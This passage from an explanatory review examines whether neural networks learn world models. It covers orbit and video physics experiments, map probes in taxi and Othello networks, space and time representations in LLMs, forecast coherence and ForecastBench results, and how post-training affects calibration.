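Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices in the training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, represented by an initially random vector. The vectors for neighbouring positions therefore began no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the best linear estimate of the coordinates from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86, too imprecise to calculate distances and forces.

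Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. This made small errors build up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. To teach the networks to correct these errors, they added noise to the earlier positions during training. With both changes, the networks predicted orbits better than those that used tokens.

Each network's representation then depended on how many past positions it received. The table gives the R² of linear probes for the force and the measurements of the ellipse.

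| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's law. If r(t) is the position at time t, Δt a short interval and a the acceleration that gravity causes, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions has to calculate the acceleration. Given 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

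The networks with 100 positions made the better predictions, but they didn't learn Newton's force rule. The ellipse and the force rule both correctly describe every orbit in the data. They would differ if something knocked the planet off course, because the old ellipse would be wrong but the force rule would still work from two positions after the knock. Liu and colleagues expect that only a network with the force rule would work in radically new situations, but they didn't test this.

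The experiment was also easier than the original, because the sun's pull was the same in every system and so the masses didn't matter. Liu and colleagues chose the window of two positions because they already knew the law. They also used only probes, so the networks may not use the force that the probes can read.

### Physical laws in generated video

Video models have to predict motion from pixels, without being given coordinates. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models on simulated shapes that moved and collided according to the laws of mechanics. The models were nearly perfect in situations like those in training, and more data and larger models improved results on new combinations of familiar elements. They failed when the motion fell outside the range of the training videos, and scaling did not fix this. They seemed to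 copy the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule, with similarity depending most on colour, then size, speed and shape.

For models trained on real footage, the true state of the scene is unknown, so researchers judge the videos the models generate. *WorldModelBench* (2025) checks whether objects move without a force, deform irregularly, pass through each other or float, and whether liquids flow naturally. Such tests can reveal a violation of physics, but a plausible video doesn't show that the model calculated any forces. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current models capture regularities that correlate with physics, such as objects usually falling, but do not treat physical laws as strict constraints.

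### What makes the difference?

The variety of the training data seems to matter most. Vafa and colleagues (2024) also applied their tests to the two original Othello networks. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the networks' moves, the random-game network still played 97% of games without an illegal move, compared with 5% for the championship network.

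Experts' games and shortest paths include only a small share of the possible games and routes. A taxi on a shortest path never makes a wrong turn, so a network trained on such routes never has to predict what follows one. The random datasets were also larger, but size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. There were ten times as many routes with simulated traffic as plain shortest paths, and the network trained on them did no better under detours. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) reports a similar benefit from variety. Networks trained only to predict what happens next in many different mazes implicitly learned maps of new ones.

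Training also has to reward the network for telling states apart. If two intersections allow the same turns, confusing them causes no errors until the routes diverge. Beckmann and colleagues report that the random-walk network first learned to group intersections by their legal turns and later learned to separate individual intersections. The grouping remained in the trained network and helped it, because when the network mistook one intersection for a similar one, the turn it predicted was often still legal.

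A different training objective can make the distinctions matter sooner. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds the task of predicting the network's own next internal vector. In the taxi world, that vector depends on which intersection the next street leads to, so learning the streets helps with the task, and the resulting map was more consistent with Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues compared two otherwise similar networks and found that a probe could recover 95% of street connections from the one trained with the extra task, compared with 82% from the other. The compression score was only slightly higher with the extra task, at 0.56 compared with 0.52.

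Architecture has mixed effects. Vafa and colleagues found in 2025 that a transformer scored lower on the inductive bias probe than recurrent networks in a world where an agent moves along a line of five positions. In the taxi world, a network with vectors of 384 numbers lost track of the position a third as often as one with vectors of 1,600, although their maps were about equally good. The smaller network used its map more reliably, even though Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to come closer to the best representation.

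### Tests in order of strength

A probe can read a quantity that the network never uses, just as someone can tell how fast a car's engine is turning from its sound, even though changing the sound would not change the car's speed. Beckmann and colleagues could read each intersection's latitude and longitude from the taxi network with an R² of 0.988, but they note that they haven't shown that the network uses these coordinates. They did show that it uses its representations of the intersections themselves, because editing those representations changed the turns.

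The tests in these experiments can be ordered by how much a positive result shows:

1. Decoding. A probe reads the quantity from the representation. This shows that the information is present in some form, but a powerful probe may do much of the calculation itself, and a failed probe may have looked for the wrong variable.
2. Decoding with controls. The probe does much better on the trained network than on one with random weights, works on new inputs and fails when the labels are shuffled. The first control matters because a probe could predict latitude with an R² of 0.53 even from an untrained taxi network.
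3. Intervention on the representation. Editing the quantity changes the output as the true rules require, and random edits of the same size do not. This shows that the network uses the quantity, at least for the task it was trained on.
4. Transfer. The network learns new tasks that depend on the same states, and generalises from a few examples as someone who knew the states would. A network can pass the intervention test and fail this one, as the Othello transformers did.
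5. Altered conditions. The network still predicts correctly after detours, on boards that no game can reach, or when a planet is knocked off course. Habits that worked on the training data no longer help, so success is strong evidence that the network has learned the rules. Failure is harder to interpret, because a network with the right map may only have lost its place.

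## How well do large language models capture real-world events and their probabilities?

Researchers don't know the rules of the real world as they do those of the artificial worlds, so they have to test large language models indirectly. They can try to read known facts from a model's representations, check whether its probabilities for related events are consistent, or ask it about future events and check its answers once the outcomes are known.

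### A map and a timeline

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on the Llama-2 models' representations of 39,585 place names and 37,539 historical figures. For the largest model, the probes predicted the coordinates of new places with an R² of 0.91 and the year a person died with an R² of 0.84. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, the R² was only 0.36.

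Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could produce a good map even if the model didn't contain one. If the model stored only which country each place is in, the probe could learn each country's average position during fitting and put both Lyon and Bordeaux in the middle of France. To check for this, they left whole countries out of the fitting. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Leaving out countries raised this share from 7% to 16%, while guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself represents space.

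*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) added a control that the original study lacked by fitting the same kind of probe to static word vectors, such as GloVe. These give each word one fixed vector based on which words it occurs with. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors.

| Basis of the prediction | Latitude (R²) | Year of death (R²) | Order within a country, by latitude (correlation) |
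|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Only the true country or century | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0 |

Someone who knew only each place's country would locate places more accurately than Llama-2. Most of Llama-2's advantage over GloVe came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the training data, the probes did worse than always guessing the missing continent's average position, whichever representation they used.

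Llama-2 does encode some geography below the country level. After Barenholtz removed everything that a place's country could predict, a new probe still ordered places within countries by latitude with a correlation of 0.55. Also removing what static vectors could predict lowered the correlation only to 0.46.

A map that comes partly from word statistics is no objection to the Platonic hypothesis, since Huh and colleagues expect the structure of the world to reach networks through what occurs together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how it could do so. They assume that how often two words occur together depends only on the distance, in space or time, between the things they name:

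P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

The PMI of two words is then ln C, so it also depends only on distance. Suppose the resulting kernel is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. If spring, summer, autumn and winter have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), their dot products equal these values. The vectors lie on a circle in calendar order, although no text had to describe the year as a circle. Karkada and colleagues derived such shapes for word vectors and found similar ones in large language models. The circle of months remained even when they removed every sentence that contained the names of two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

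What writers pay attention to can still distort the scale. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 language models to rate how similar pairs of years were, from 1525 to 2524. For two years i and j on the same side of 2025, the distance that best fitted most models' ratings was

| ln |2025 − i| − ln |2025 − j| |

This makes 1950 and 2000 almost nine times as far apart as 1600 and 1650, though the two gaps would be equal in a kernel faithful to physical time. Li and colleagues chose 2025 as the reference year, and a separate estimate put it between 2010 and 2024 for the five models with a fairly clear one. They also found uneven spacing between years in text-embedding models, and suggest that it comes from the training text.

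Some evidence suggests that models use their spatial representations. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited these representations in two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, which changed the models' next-word predictions and their performance on a geographical task. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an intervention of this kind, in which researchers moved a city's representation away from the one that matched its coordinates, and the model got worse at naming the city's country. This doesn't show that the model has a map, because the same edit could also disrupt a model that stored only each city's country.

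### Do the probabilities add up?

P(Z) covers events that could have turned out differently, as well as settled facts such as places and dates. In any joint distribution, the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, and two events together are never more likely than either one alone.

A forecaster that gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5 is incoherent in de Finetti's sense. Suppose it buys two tickets at those prices, one that returns £1 if the event happens and one that returns £1 if it doesn't. It pays £1.10 and gets back £1, so it loses 10p either way. We also know before the outcome that at least one of the two probabilities is wrong by five percentage points or more.

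A language model's next-token probabilities always define a single distribution over texts, but the probabilities stated in its answers to separate questions can still be incoherent.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured it with ten rules of probability. Their main metric is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster's numbers in a certain kind of market. If the forecaster gives an event p and its negation q, the profit is

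−2 ln [√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

The metric is zero when p + q = 1. For p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues set as the threshold for failing a check. For p = 0.89 and q = 0.01, whose sum also differs from 1 by 0.1, it is over five times as large, because errors near 0 and 1 increase the metric more.

OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, often failed the checks. The table shows its failure rate on questions from forecasting sites and on questions written from news articles.

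| Rule | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| A reworded question gets the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A | 27% | 18% |
| "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone, and not too unlikely given both | 24% | 23% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

Paleka and colleagues also compared coherence with accuracy, using the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Less coherent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores, with an overall correlation of 0.62 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on the news questions. However, coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. For example, a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the first two checks in the table.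 Adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules also didn't reliably improve its accuracy.

Newer models' forecasts still break the rules of probability. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 1, but the model's mean squared violation was 0.047, which corresponds to a sum that is off by about 0.22. The researchers then tried several ways of correcting the forecasts.

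| Correction | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "the options add up to 1" |
|---|---|---|
| A small model trained to reconcile related forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent set of numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| A language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

Much of the incoherence must be systematic, because averaging ten runs should have removed most of it if random variation between runs were the only cause. The trained model received the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the probability, and without that reasoning the improvement in accuracy fell to 2.7%. The reasoning probably helped by showing which forecast had better evidence behind it.

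### Forecasting events after the training data ends

A model can recall the result of an old election, so a fair test of its forecasts needs events that it can't have read about. Testing on questions whose answers are already known is risky even when the questions postdate the training data, because a search may return an article that reveals the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions claims, based on such tests, that models beat top forecasters. Yuan and colleagues used only questions published after their models' training data ended, and limited searches to news from before each question's release.

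*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a stricter test that accepts forecasts only on questions nobody can answer yet. According to Epoch AI, the questions come either from prediction markets, where people bet on events, or from databases such as Yahoo! Finance. In 2024, the best language models did worse than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

A forecaster who knows the true probability of an uncertain event still gets an average Brier score above zero. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.22. The extra 0.01 is the squared error in the forecast probability, (0.7 − 0.6)². For real events, nobody knows the best possible score, just as nobody knows the entropy of text. Researchers therefore compare models with skilled people. This shows whose forecasts are closer to the true probabilities,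 if there are any, but not how close they are.

In spring 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI system on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). These scores correspond to 80.3 and 75.8 on ForecastBench's scale, where higher is better. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up.

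Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the models answer new questions. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable each month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges the limitation.

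Live tournaments avoid this problem because people and machines answer the same questions. Professional forecasters outscored bots in all four quarterly comparisons on the forecasting site Metaculus from the third quarter of 2024 to the second of 2025, though one of the margins could have been due to chance. The professionals were still ahead in February 2026, when Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, cautions that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests.

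The questions are also an unrepresentative sample of the world's events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that they include chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. Good scores show how well models predict the kinds of event that people bet on or databases record, which are a small part of P(Z).

### How much of the skill is the model's own?

The winning systems add a scaffold to a language model. The scaffold is a program that guides the model through a long process of research, sends it to search for evidence, and combines the results. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked one such system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%. Other systems combine models from several companies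 or use data behind paywalls.

Telling the Future describes fast research as the machines' main advantage and judgement as their weakness. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. No model could have had those facts in its weights. Such a forecast is a probability given current evidence, so its accuracy depends on finding that evidence as well as on what the model learned in training.

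Alexander estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Astral Codex Ten, that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If so, most of the improvement comes from better models. But ChatGPT and Claude can also search the web, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their accuracy comes from retrieval and how much from the distribution the model has learned.

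On market questions, a forecaster can also copy the current market price, which ForecastBench supplies. That price already combines many people's opinions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters with someone who only repeats the price. By 11 August 2026, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it after a correction for testing 527 forecasters at once. The superforecasters' median and one AI system came closest to beating it. A model could therefore match superforecasters on these questions largely by copying people's probabilities.

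A joint distribution also contains every conditional probability, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a certain party wins an election. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. Experts told him that the systems had probably improved but were still behind top superforecasters. A system can therefore forecast single events well without having learned equally well how events depend on each other. Even correct conditional probabilities wouldn't show whether the election result causes the crash.

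### What post-training does to probabilities

The first stage of training, on text, produces a base model, and its log loss is lowest when its probabilities match the data. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards answers that people prefer. It usually also penalises the KL divergence from the original model, with a weight β. If the original model gives an answer y the probability p(y) and the reward is r(y), the best possible new probability is proportional to

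p(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose the original model is calibrated and gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%. Each answer's reward is its chance of being right, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and β is 0.1. Training raises the odds on A from 2.3:1 to about 127:1, a probability of 99%. The new model answers correctly more often than the original, which picks B 30% of the time, but its probabilities no longer show how uncertain the answer is.

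*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested whether answers with the same meaning were right as often as the model's probabilities implied. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base version and one trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than one further trained on people's preferences, which was significantly miscalibrated. The first two were trained with losses that reward accurate probabilities. Base models also became miscalibrated, usually underconfident, when they reasoned step by step before answering, so post-training isn't the only cause of miscalibration.

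The reward used in RLHF can add to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that assistants are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when the same answer comes from the user.

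A base model is often better calibrated than the assistant built from it. *SupportCal* (2026) uses this to recalibrate the assistant, adjusting the spread of its probabilities to bring them closer to the base model's, without needing correct answers. But most of this evidence concerns questions that already have answers. A model can be calibrated about whether its answers are right and still reproduce reporting bias when it continues ordinary text.

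### One distribution or many?

A base model continues news reports, novels and conspiracy forums, and murders are far more common in detective stories than in local news. If c is the kind of document, the model's probability for a text has the form

P(text) = Σ P(c) × P(text | c), summed over all kinds of document

This single distribution over texts could arise in two ways. The model might have one distribution over events and also represent the habits of each kind of writer, including how far they depart from the facts. Or it might have a separate distribution over events for each kind of document. We can't tell which from the text probabilities alone, just as we couldn't tell how many black sheep there were from how often they were mentioned.

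There is some evidence that language models store settled facts in a form shared across contexts. Gurnee and Tegmark found that explicitly asking for a place's coordinates hardly changed how well a probe could read them, although putting random words before the name made the results worse. Probes trained on one kind of place, such as cities, also largely worked on others, such as natural landmarks. A single probe shouldn't work this well across contexts if the model kept a separate map for each.

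Probabilities seem to depend more on context. A model with a single distribution over events should give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question, unless the wording itself carries information. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that answers from Llama 2's chat version varied more between paraphrases than answers from its base version, and suggests that post-training may cause the difference. o1-mini failed more than half of the paraphrase checks. But o1-mini and GPT-5.1 had both gone through post-training, so their incoherence may be weak evidence about their base models.
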